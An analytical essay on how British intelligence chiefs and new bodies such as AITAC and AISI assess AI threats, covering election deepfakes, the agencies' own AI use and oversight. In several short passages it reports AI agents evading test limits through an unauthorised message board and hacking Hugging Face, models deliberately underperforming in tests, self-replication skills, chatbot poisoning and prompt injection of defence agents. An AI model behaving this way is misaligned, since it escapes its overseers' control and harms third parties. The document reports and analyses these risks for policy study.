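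If the fear of fakes damages trust as much as the fakes do, even accurate public warnings, including those from intelligence chiefs, do some harm. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by showing some people a deepfake, others a warning about deepfakes and others neither, then asking them all how much they trust a piece of genuine footage.

Finally, the tools of 2024 may have been weak. This seems plausible for video, but less so for persuasion in general. In August and September 2024, within about two months of the British election, researchers had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale of support, about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.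 It may have done better than the tailored messages because a chatbot can answer objections. But the volunteers had agreed to talk to it. A foreign agency would first have to get British voters into a political conversation with a chatbot, and nobody is known to have done that on a large scale in 2024.

More than one of these explanations may be right, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
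|---|---|
| The threat was overstated | Effects stay small in close elections, despite better fakes and no better defences |
| The defences worked | Records of serious attempts that platforms or agencies stopped, and more harm in countries with weaker protection |
| Hostile states did not try hard | Intelligence on what they planned and spent |
| The harm is to trust, and slow | Surveys of the same people over several years, in which trust falls furthest among those who saw fakes |
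| The tools were weak | Effects that grow as models improve, while attempts and defences stay about the same |

Platforms hold most of the evidence in the second row, and intelligence services hold the evidence in the third. GCHQ could probably say more than it has about whether anyone seriously tried to interfere. Public evidence indicates that there was little AI material and that it reached people who already agreed with it, which is enough to explain why the national result did not change. Predicting the next election would require knowing why there was so little, which remains unexplained.

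### British elections since 2024

In October 2025 McCallum said that states exploit AI to manipulate elections. Given what the government had said about 2024, he was presumably referring to other countries or to minor efforts in Britain.

The techniques have changed since 2024. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, found that people used AI during that year's elections to run financial scams and to try to keep voters at home. Others poisoned chatbots' data by planting false material for them to pick up and repeat.

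The case British officials cite most is from Ireland, where a deepfake video in October 2025 showed Catherine Connolly, a candidate for president, announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reported that in May 2024 CETaS had listed false claims of withdrawal among the likely tactics. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, said in October 2026 that a video like this in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". It might, but Connolly won, so her case is rather poor evidence that the tactic works, though it is good evidence that someone will try it.

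Rangarajan also described a trial the Commission ran during the May 2026 local elections. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that an AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the ten had no great effect. The figures do not measure how many fakes the system missed.

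The Commission wants to warn candidates within three hours, roughly the time a fake takes to go viral, without waiting to find out who made it. Intelligence services identify the source first. Establishing that a foreign state is behind a video matters for diplomacy and prosecutions, but it can take weeks or months, by which time the election is usually over. Rangarajan thought other bodies might be better placed than the Commission to monitor social media, and asked for a more "sovereign capability". He did not say that GCHQ or MI5 should do this, and there would be strong objections to either of them reading what voters post.

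He called an attempt to use deepfakes against Britain "absolutely certain", which is stronger than the NCSC's "almost certainly" of 2023, though both are forecasts of use. More surprisingly, he said the Commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias" on social media, meaning that a platform starts recommending one side's posts during a campaign and suppressing the other's. He did not name the platform. If he is right, this could matter more than any deepfake, because a change to a feed reaches all its users and leaves nothing for a fact-checker to debunk. But his wording, "we think we have detected to some extent", was cautious, and outsiders have no data to check the claim.

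After the May 2026 elections in England, one in ten people said they had seen a deepfake, according to Monaghan (2026) in *Big Tech is failing our democracy*, compared with 6% in the Turing Institute's earlier survey. Because these were separate surveys, the difference may not reflect a real rise. Monaghan also describes an AI-generated video in which a Scottish Labour councillor seemed to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta said the video broke no rules and left it online until the company's Oversight Board ordered its removal.

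In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Freeman was later one of about six MPs who discussed adding rules on deepfakes to the government's elections bill, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of Next Elections*.

In a debate on that bill, peers called for a ban on political deepfakes. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government refused because it said there is no "reliable" way to tell whether content comes from AI. In January, Jarvis had told MPs that the government was assessing technology to detect deepfakes (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence with the Minister for Security*, 2026). The assessment evidently had not produced anything ministers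 were willing to rely on.

The government's reason is stronger against some bans than others. A platform that had to remove every political deepfake automatically would need a reliable detector, but a court trying one person for one video could use other evidence instead, such as Freeman's statement that he had never defected. The hardest case would be a supposed secret recording like the one of Starmer, because the victim's denial may be the only evidence, and a politician would also deny a damaging recording that was genuine.

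## The agencies' case for using AI themselves

The chiefs who warn about AI also run services that rely on it, and they defended using it in public long before they worried about machines escaping control. They argue that analysts cannot read all the data the services collect, that Britain's adversaries use AI and will not limit their use of it, and that trained people still make the important decisions. Some of these claims can be checked against what judges, a parliamentary committee and an independent reviewer have published.

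### GCHQ's 2021 paper

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, a February 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, gives the fullest version of the argument. GCHQ wrote that the world's data was almost doubling every two years. At that rate, an agency would face 32 times as much data after a decade, and it could not hire enough analysts to match.

In a paper, GCHQ proposed using AI to recognise malicious software by its behaviour, follow traffickers' payments, find grooming in chat rooms and detect fake accounts. Software that sorted images of child abuse could also spare analysts from looking at all of them. Professional Security reported that Sir Jeremy Fleming, then GCHQ's director, called AI "already invaluable in many of our missions". But nearly all the paper's examples describe what AI *could* do, so readers could not tell which tools GCHQ already had.

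GCHQ's paper was fairly restrained about adversaries, stating that they were "actively considering" how to use AI against Britain and that a growing number of states used it for disinformation. This threat justifies some uses of AI better than others. If an enemy writes malicious software with AI, defenders have a good reason to use AI to find it. But that does not justify searching British travel records under looser rules, because the search affects the travellers in the same way whatever the enemy does.

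GCHQ promised "augmented intelligence", in which software would gather information and flag what seemed important, and an analyst would decide what to do about it. GCHQ took this model partly from the think tank RUSI, whose 2020 review of AI in national security it had funded. GCHQ wrote that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted" with independent decisions about individuals. The word "yet" means GCHQ could change its position as the software improves.

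MI5 and MI6 have made much the same case more briefly. In his 2025 speech, MI5's Ken McCallum described two uses of AI, both for searching large amounts of material. Moore and Metreweli both promised that AI would support MI6's officers, not replace them.

### Why people have to check the flags

Suppose that an agency had a tool that flagged 99% of people who posed a threat and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that it applied the tool to a million people, of whom 100 were threats. (These numbers are illustrative, and are not estimates for any real tool.)

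| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The tool finds all but one of the threats. It also flags 9,999 innocent people, because there are so many more of them. Only 99 of the 10,098 people it flags are threats, so an officer who acted on every flag without checking would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

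The tool is still very useful, because it cuts the average number of people the agency would have to look at to find one threat from 10,000 to about 102. The danger is that someone misunderstands what a flag means. If the tool's designer truthfully told a minister that it was 99% accurate, the minister might conclude that a flagged person was almost certainly a threat, when the correct term on the probability yardstick would be "remote chance".

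Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute looked at how AI affects judgements like this in a 2024 study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the government's intelligence assessments. According to Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions*, they found that officials still needed better ways to explain AI's uncertainties to people making high-stakes decisions, and that analysts who use its results needed more guidance.

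A human check reduces the errors but does not remove them. If reviewers judged 95% of the innocent people and 95% of the threats correctly, they would still flag about 500 innocent people and 94 threats, so roughly five out of six people they flagged would be innocent. The reviewers would also need information that the tool had not used, or they might repeat its mistakes. At an hour per person, the checks would keep about six analysts busy for a year. An analyst who has just cleared a hundred people in a row will also be tempted to clear the next one without looking properly.

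The Technology Advisory Panel, a group of experts who advise the judges overseeing surveillance, has published questions for anyone assessing an AI tool. The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) covers the harm that false positives do, whether people can realistically inspect results as fast as a model produces them, and whether one model's output goes straight into another without human intervention. If it does, an early mistake could pass through several systems before anyone sees it.

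### Defences that act at machine speed

GCHQ made an exception to human review for cyber defence. It wrote in 2021 that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person to confirm its decision. Attackers can move through a network very quickly, so people have to set the rules in advance and let software apply them.

In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler announced what could be a much bigger exception. In her Bletchley Park lecture, published by ThePrint, she said GCHQ had developed the blueprint for a national defence that would build in "agentic AI" (autonomous systems) working at machine speed. Greenberg reported in *GCHQ Announces New National AI Cyber Shield* that the agents would detect threats to critical infrastructure such as airlines and telecoms.

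The National Cyber Security Centre already runs automated defences. It scans millions of ports, the points at which computers accept connections, and sets up decoys to attract attackers, as The Stack noted. An AI agent could do more because it can choose its own next step. The case for using agents grew stronger in November 2026, when the centre's staff described attacks that used them. But Keast-Butler gave few details and did not say what the agents would be allowed to do without asking anyone. GCHQ had not answered The Stack's questions by the time the article came out.

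The answer matters because some mistakes do much more harm than others. If software blocks a harmless website, someone can unblock it an hour later, but if it disconnects an airline's booking system, passengers may be stranded. Even a system that reacted wrongly to only one event in 100,000 would make 100 mistakes a day if it examined ten million events daily. An attacker might also use hidden instructions to trick the agents into doing the damage.

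GCHQ could therefore end up with a system rather like the ones McCallum warned about, with access to critical networks and too fast for people to supervise step by step. Such a system would be hard to reconcile with Metreweli's request that developers keep a human at the decision point, unless setting the rules beforehand counts as doing so.

### What Lord Anderson found inside the agencies

The best independent account of how the agencies use AI comes from David Anderson, a barrister and peer whom the government asked in January 2023 to review parts of the main surveillance law. His team spent long periods at all three agencies. Anderson (2023) reported in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that the agencies had used machine learning for many years, and that until then they had used it to sort large volumes of data so that people could make the decisions. This supports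 the agencies' claims about data and human judgement.

His examples also match what the chiefs say. MI5's analysts labelled images to train a model to recognise firearms, then used it to concentrate on the most promising pictures. GCHQ's researchers built a tool that searches for key words in English and a foreign language at once, so analysts can sort documents in languages they do not read.

When the agencies help the police, they supply leads, and the police then look for evidence that would stand up in court. Anderson pointed out that prosecutors would not charge someone with accessing child abuse images just because an algorithm suggested they were guilty. This protects suspects, but a lot of intelligence work never reaches a court. Someone whom MI5 watches for a month because an algorithm wrongly flagged them will probably never find out, and so be unable to complain.

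Anderson was impressed by the agencies' work on AI ethics and hoped they would publish more of it. He thought nobody could reliably predict whether AI would do more for those who threaten Britain or for those who protect it. He submitted his review in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later, Keast-Butler said GCHQ was "embedding" frontier AI deeper into its operations. Anderson's review is good evidence about tools that search and sort, but it came too early to cover that frontier AI.

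### Lighter rules for bulk data

A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies and probably never will be. Examples include passport records, travel records and telephone directories. The agencies have used such collections for more than a century, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee first disclosed this to the public in 2015. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needs a warrant to keep and examine such a dataset. A minister and a judge must both approve the warrant, an arrangement officials call the double lock.

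AI gives the agencies another reason to want this data, because models need a great many examples to learn from. Companies and universities routinely train models on text from billions of web pages. That text includes personal information, so an intelligence agency may need a warrant to use it.

The agencies told Anderson that the rules were slowing them down. At MI5, the median time to get a new warrant was over three months. Military staff overseas could not transfer a dataset to intelligence officers working in the same room. Data scientists, whom the agencies struggle to recruit, were baffled that they needed months of paperwork to use standard training data that anyone else could download.

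The agencies wanted lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles and company registers. They proposed to approve these datasets themselves. Verdict, citing The Guardian, called this lobbying. The word seems fair, although the Home Office had published its view that the existing safeguards were excessive for some data.

Anderson supported the lighter rules but insisted that a judge should approve which datasets went into the new category, because the agencies would always have an interest in putting them there. His findings support keeping the judges. He considered the double lock the least serious of the problems the agencies raised, and they called it "reasonably efficient". They lost more time checking datasets for sensitive material before approval, and storing data and keeping records after it. MI5 also hoped to halve its delays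 just by simplifying its own procedures.

Parliament created the new category, which requires approval by judges, in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. MI5 and MI6 had estimated that about 20% of their existing datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%. Anderson warned that the proportion could rise well above these estimates once approval became easier.

Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, leads the judges who approve warrants and the inspectors who check how public bodies use them. His office, IPCO, discussed a draft government code on the new category in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The draft suggested that an agency's purpose could help decide whether a dataset qualified, for instance if the agency wanted the data to build machine learning models. Anderson's team had leaned towards something similar, since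 training a model does not involve looking anyone up. IPCO agreed that the purpose was relevant but said it could count against lighter rules.

IPCO's view seems right. Suppose an agency trains a model on holiday photographs that people have posted online. The holidaymakers lose very little if the model learns to recognise pistols, but if it learns to recognise their faces, it could later pick any of them out of a crowd.

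The 2024 Act also requires a double-lock warrant before an agency examines certain datasets that another organisation holds. IPCO expected these examinations to be difficult to audit. A search can leave records on the other organisation's computers that reveal whom the agency is interested in. The agencies would rather leave no records there, but inspectors may then have nothing to check.

### What critics say, and how the agencies answer

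Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, told Anderson that the existing safeguards were "wholly inadequate". Liberty opposed bulk powers in principle. Privacy International argued that people had predicted most recent changes in technology when the government was planning the 2016 Act, so those changes could not justify weakening it. Anderson agreed about the predictions but still thought the practical case for changing the Act was compelling.

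An obvious objection to bulk data is that most of the people it describes are not suspected of anything. In 2016 the government answered that analysts look only at the few who are of intelligence interest. AI weakens that answer, because a model that searches for unusual patterns has to process everyone's records, even if analysts read very few of them.

GCHQ acknowledged in 2021 that researchers disagree about whether AI makes the intrusion worse. Some fear that several AI systems together could intrude more than each would alone. Others think AI protects privacy, because analysts have less personal data to read. Both can be true in the example of the million people, where the tool spares almost 990,000 of them any human attention but directs analysts to 9,999 innocent ones. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) developed a framework for weighing such intrusion over a system's whole life, which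 is better than considering only the moment when an analyst opens a file.

GCHQ also conceded that some of its most powerful methods are "black boxes", meaning that a person cannot always work out why a model reached its conclusion. It promised to test each model's reliability, show users the margin of error and treat a conclusion about an individual as only part of the evidence. These precautions are sensible, but reliability tests don't explain why a model flagged a particular person, which that person would need to know to challenge a decision.

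about:intel, a website about surveillance, criticised GCHQ for offering vague ethics where it should have started from human rights. This is only partly fair. GCHQ did say that it assesses whether any intrusion is necessary and proportionate, both when it trains a model on operational data and when it uses the model, and that the commissioner's inspectors can audit these assessments. The promises about fairness and diversity are much harder for an outsider to enforce.

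The inspectors have little money for this. They oversee about 600 public bodies on a 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million, around 4% less than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. In 2024 the judges refused only one of 159 applications for bulk personal dataset warrants. The figures don't show whether this is because the agencies prepare their applications very carefully or because the judges are lenient.

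Oversight of AI is new. IPCO decided only in 2024 which AI systems fell within its remit. The technology chapter of its annual report describes how inspectors will identify such systems but gives no findings about them. That report was still the newest on IPCO's *Annual Reports* web page in August 2026. In a newsletter, IPCO (2025) said it was interested in AI that public bodies use with their investigatory powers, particularly where it affects privacy or widens surveillance. A cyber defence agent that monitors networks with their owners' permission might fall outside that description.

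Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* questioned whether the Technology Advisory Panel, with six members, some of them former spies, could adequately scrutinise three intelligence agencies. The former spies' experience does help them know what to check. But the panel can only advise, and IPCO states that its advice cannot constrain the judges. The pool of experts is also small. Muffy Calder, who chairs the panel, co-wrote the 2023 framework that the panel's list of questions builds on. Another member worked on Anderson's review. GCHQ is a strategic partner of the Alan Turing Institute, which published the framework. These overlaps are not improper, because few people both understand the technology and have clearance to see secrets, but they make the checks on the agencies less independent of one another than they appear.

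Parliament's oversight has problems too. In a press notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee complains of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, though it welcomes the first signs of improvement (ISC, 2025).

The agencies' best defence is that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) finds their compliance generally good and describes a "healthy culture of self-reporting". But self-reporting depends on candour, and MI5 gave courts false evidence about an informant known as Agent X. Leveson called the findings in that case "extremely serious" in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*.

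### Whether dependence on AI affects the warnings

The agencies could not easily give up AI, and they need companies to supply much of it. In 2021, GCHQ expected private firms to keep making most of the investment. At Bletchley Park, Keast-Butler said the days of state-owned supercomputers were "long gone". According to the text on ThePrint, she mentioned new partnerships with "frontier AI labs" but did not name the labs or explain what each side provides. She also said Britain could control its digital future without making all its own technology if it managed its suppliers carefully.

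An intelligence agency that is a customer of AI companies has reasons to be polite about them. A chief who publicly called a company's model too dangerous might lose early access to the next one, and a chief who called for a halt to development would be holding back her own service's tools. Working closely with the companies could also make the chiefs' warnings stronger, because some of the people who build frontier models are very worried about them, and officials may come to share their fears.

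GCHQ's record fits the idea that relying on AI discourages agencies from warning about it, though other explanations are plausible. GCHQ appears to use AI the most of the three services, and its director has said the least about loss of control. Its 2021 paper, which it wrote partly to win public trust in its own use of AI, described computers with general intelligence as "firmly the stuff of science fiction". But GCHQ was probably just repeating a common view, since Anderson, who had no AI programme to defend, called such systems "a distant fantasy" two years later. Its more recent silence may be because the AI Security Institute is responsible for the subject.

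McCallum and Metreweli both praised AI as useful to their own officers but also warned that it might escape human control. Metreweli also asked developers to accept outside testing before release, which some would find inconvenient.

Dependence seems to affect what the chiefs recommend more than what they warn about. They have mostly asked other people to show restraint or do extra work: developers to test their models, governments to agree on limits and businesses to improve their security. When the law slowed the agencies' own use of AI, they asked for it to be loosened. They may have been right, and Anderson largely agreed. But they argued that strict rules were holding back responsible people while others moved faster, and a frontier AI company could make the same argument against the limits Metreweli wants.

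GCHQ promised in 2021 to take difficult decisions about when *not* to use AI. It would be easier to believe that the agencies accept the kind of restraint they ask of others if GCHQ gave an example of a useful tool it had rejected as too risky.

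## New bodies for assessing AI risk

By December 2026 the British state had three specialist bodies working on AI risk with the intelligence agencies' help. The newest was the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). The others were the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small research laboratory.

### What is public about AITAC

McCallum announced AITAC on 13 October 2026, in the speech in which he called AI a risk in itself. Constantin reported that the centre is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. Its analysts use secret and public sources, according to Khanna. McCallum said their job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

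When asked how this would work, he said AITAC would give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments did not put forward competing views. Its main readers are therefore presumably ministers and officials. In the remarks journalists reported, he did not say who its head would answer to. AITAC probably reports to him, as MI5's two older assessment centres do.

The accounts of the launch don't give the centre's budget or staff numbers, or name its head. They also don't indicate whether AITAC will publish anything or whether AI companies have agreed to share information with it. Some of this may never become public, because the government publishes one combined budget for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which would not list a new centre separately.

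AITAC most likely covers loss of control as well as misuse, but MI5 has not plainly said so. AISI's staff study AI systems that act on their own, and it would be odd for McCallum to describe AI as a danger in itself and then set up a centre that ignored the subject. The Security Service Act 1989 would allow the wider remit. It gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, "in particular" against spies, terrorists and saboteurs, and the words "in particular" leave room for a threat with no person behind it. On the other hand, two of AITAC's three named partners deal mainly with criminals and hackers, and MI5 normally uses the word "threat" for something that people do.

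The rest of government was more explicit. The day before the speech, ministers said they would consider how a planned law on cyber security could protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials defined loss of control as a risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which is very close to McCallum's wording in 2025.

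### What a joint centre can do

The model for AITAC is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government set up at MI5's headquarters in June 2003. Eight months earlier, bombers had killed 202 people in Bali, more than twenty of them British. MI5 was then responsible for assessing such threats, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded that it had seriously misjudged the threat in Bali. JTAC brought analysts from the agencies, the police, the armed forces and several departments into one office.

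An agency working alone sees mostly what it collects itself. Analysts on loan to a joint centre can still consult their home organisations' files and know whom to ring there. They have to agree on one judgement and express it on one scale, so ministers do not receive conflicting assessments from different agencies. Because they do not run the investigations, it is also a little easier for them to conclude that a colleague's alarming case amounts to nothing. JTAC's analysts set the national terrorism threat level without ministers' approval, and police forces and airports adjust their security to match it.

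The biological threat that worries McCallum most shows why AI might need similar treatment. If MI5 discovered a man asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen more infectious, it could find out what he intended and whom he knew. AISI could test whether the chatbot's answers would help him. Crime investigators might know whether he had bought laboratory equipment, and the NCSC might know whether he had broken into a university's network. Each could easily misjudge the threat alone. MI5 might overestimate the threat from a man with violent opinions whose chatbot was useless to him, and AISI might worry about a capable model that nobody dangerous was using.

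A centre like this would also have to decide which attackers to worry about. McCallum emphasised unsophisticated ones. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons at King's College London, considered states and well-resourced groups the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (Constantin quotes the remark from The Guardian). If she is right, the most important intelligence would come from abroad. MI6 may contribute, although McCallum did not name it among the partners.

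Joint centres still make mistakes. In May 2005 JTAC's analysts lowered the threat level, and six weeks later four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The parliamentary committee later decided that lowering it had been reasonable given what the analysts knew. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Joint Intelligence Committee also gave ministers an agreed account of Saddam Hussein's weapons that was largely wrong.

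That danger seems greater with AI than with terrorism. JTAC's analysts can study hundreds of past plots. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape control, and well-informed experts disagree enormously about how likely a disaster is. If AITAC's analysts averaged those views into one moderate sentence, ministers would lose the most useful information, which is how far apart the experts are. The centre could avoid this by reporting the disagreement as part of its judgement, though the result would be less tidy than McCallum promised.

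### The AI Security Institute

AITAC depends heavily on AISI for technical knowledge. AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023 with £100 million, and took its original name, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn that AI might escape human control. She is therefore aware of that risk, but has not discussed it publicly.

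In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse and promised to work more closely with the defence and security agencies. Kyle explained the change by citing the risk that people might misuse AI against Britain.

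The government still seems interested in AI systems that misbehave by themselves, though the institute's new name might suggest otherwise. Since the change, the institute has kept testing for such behaviour and has started a fund for alignment research. The work it dropped was mostly on bias and other social harms. Presenting AISI as a security body probably made it easier for MI5 to work with it. According to Khanna, McCallum said in October 2026 that the intelligence agencies were working with the institute to stay more capable than people who would misuse AI.

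AISI's findings on autonomous behaviour are mixed, and have become more worrying. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best models of 2023 passed about 5% of these tests, and the best models of 2025 passed about 60%. The testers did not think that models could yet copy themselves outside the laboratory, where they would have to get past real security and avoid notice. They also found that models could deliberately do badly in a test when told to. If a model hid its abilities without being told to, AISI's tests would be misleadingly reassuring.

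In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident to the AI minister in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked what it meant for Britain's safety framework.

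AISI can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. This may explain why Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. An institute with a legal right of access could criticise companies more freely. But companies that cooperate willingly may show testers more than a law would require, and their engineers can explain oddities that a visiting inspector would miss.

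People also move between government and AI companies. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford had been vice-chair of the advisory board on which Keast-Butler sat. Such moves are to be expected in a small field, and they help officials understand what the companies are doing. They also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether AISI or the government has been lenient with a developer.

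### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The third body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), works mainly on protecting computers. Pat McFadden, the minister then responsible for cyber security, announced it at a NATO conference in London in November 2024, in a speech largely about Russian cyberattacks. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government gave it an initial £8.22 million and hoped that companies would add more.

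LASR's researchers study how AI changes cyberattacks and defences, and how an attacker might corrupt an AI system, for example by tampering with its training data. AISI puts more effort into studying how models behave when nobody has tampered with them. The two subjects overlap in practice. If a company's AI agent starts copying confidential files to an outside computer, its engineers will want to know whether somebody hijacked it or whether it was pursuing its task too zealously, and the evidence might look much the same in both cases. McFadden launched LASR as a response to hostile states, so its launch is good evidence that GCHQ takes AI-enabled hacking seriously, but weak evidence of the agency's view of loss of control.

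### What companies and officials told MPs

On the afternoon of McCallum's speech, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AI companies and officials. The committee had published some possible questions beforehand in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether the companies would accept a legal duty to report deception, unauthorised copying and signs that "human control may be failing".

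The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows close ties between the government, AISI and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, appeared on the first panel with former employees of AI companies. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who was Sunak's chief of staff when the government founded AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had advised Sunak on AI.

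OpenAI's witness was Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. When MPs asked about rogue AI, the company told them "I cannot assure the committee" and said that more incidents might come to light, Constantin reported. That could mean that OpenAI's systems will misbehave again, or that they already have and the company has not yet found or disclosed it. The second possibility is worse for a body like AITAC, which cannot assess incidents that nobody has told it about. OpenAI still deserves some credit for the answer, because no developer could honestly have promised that there would be no more incidents.

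Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This is Byrne's summary, and he was campaigning for regulation, but it fits a letter the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had sent him three weeks earlier, which said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

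*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's defences. Among them are that the state has no legal right to examine a model, that it has no power to stop a dangerous system, and that incident reporting is not compulsory. Another gap concerns models that companies use internally but have not released. Metreweli's proposal in Doha to test models before release would not close that gap.

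### What the new bodies cost

Economists distinguish costly signals from cheap ones. An action is very weak evidence that a government is worried if an unworried government would find it just as easy. Published figures give a rough idea of what each body costs.

| Body | Announced | Public funding | Staff | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | November 2023 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None: companies grant access voluntarily |
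| LASR | November 2024 | £8.22 million to start | Not published | None |
| AITAC | October 2026 | Not published | Not published | None announced |

AISI is the most convincing commitment. A government that only wanted to look concerned could have set up a much smaller institute. Labour ministers could have closed it after the 2024 election, but they renamed it and kept funding it. Its budget is still modest compared with what AI companies spend. If that budget has stayed near £66 million, Metreweli's figure of 0.004% implies that the world spends about £1.65 trillion a year on AI.

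AITAC could be very cheap. Even with 50 staff costing £150,000 each, including overheads (both figures are guesses), it would need £7.5 million a year, about a ninth of AISI's budget, and AISI and the other partners may keep paying the staff they lend. Announcing the centre in a speech also brings good publicity before the centre has assessed anything.

Money is a poor measure of an assessment centre, though, because the centre mainly uses the time of skilled people who could be doing other work. McCallum says MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, so he could use good analysts elsewhere. AISI's specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they test, and time they spend at Thames House is time away from testing. MI5 also risks its reputation, because once AITAC has told ministers in writing that a danger is "unlikely", a later inquiry can hold MI5 to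 that word. McCallum took no such risk when he said "we're on the case" in 2025. AITAC is therefore decent evidence that he wants to know how serious the AI threat is, but weaker evidence that he has already decided, because a centre meant to separate bluster from realities might well conclude that some of the fears are bluster.

New legal powers would have been stronger evidence of commitment, because ministers would have had to argue with companies whose investment they want. In their October announcement, they avoided that argument by saying only that they would "explore" strengthening the cyber security bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses, cases where something almost goes wrong. The firmest part of the announcement was the extension of two trials of AI in government cyber defence, which had helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses. The NCSC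 and AISI had also begun to work out how the state should respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which officials thought could spread faster and wider than the emergencies they normally plan for.

In the same Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was still only advice in December 2026. If AISI's testers found a model they thought nobody could control, they could tell its developer and AITAC's analysts could tell ministers, but the developer could still release it.

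## How far a spy chief's speech shows what the service thinks

A new centre or a larger budget is some evidence of what officials believe, but for most of what the chiefs have said about AI, the only evidence is the speech itself. A speech can mislead because people in the service know it is false, or because they sincerely believe something that is wrong. MI5's false evidence to the courts about an informant is a well-documented British example of the first, and the government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons is one of the second, although neither was a speech.

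### The case for trusting the speeches

Staff prepare a chief's speech in advance, and somebody has to check that it reveals no secrets, since the law restricts what the services may disclose. Officials in other departments presumably look for anything that contradicts government policy. These checks make an accidental claim unlikely, but they are less likely to catch exaggeration, because a person looking for leaks has no reason to cut a vague sentence that is slightly too alarming.

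A chief who kept predicting attacks that never came would also find it harder to persuade the people who rely on the service's judgement. Ministers sign warrants based on what MI5 tells them, companies spend money on its advice, and courts usually accept its view of what would damage national security. But this discourages only predictions that could turn out wrong, and McCallum's "potential future risks" have no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong about them. After a disaster, an inquiry will ask why the chief gave no warning, whereas hardly anyone complains about a mild warning that came to nothing. That gives a prudent chief a reason to mention nearly every risk at least once.

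The chiefs see secret material and have long practice in judging it. In October 2026 McCallum mentioned his thirty years of assessing reports of threats and said, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation", as Khanna reported. His access and experience are a good reason to believe him about terrorist plots, but a weaker reason to believe him about loss of control, where AI companies and the AI Security Institute (AISI) hold most of the evidence. Assessing terrorist threats gives him little practice at predicting what an AI model will do, though it may still help him recognise an unfounded report.

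### What else a speech is for

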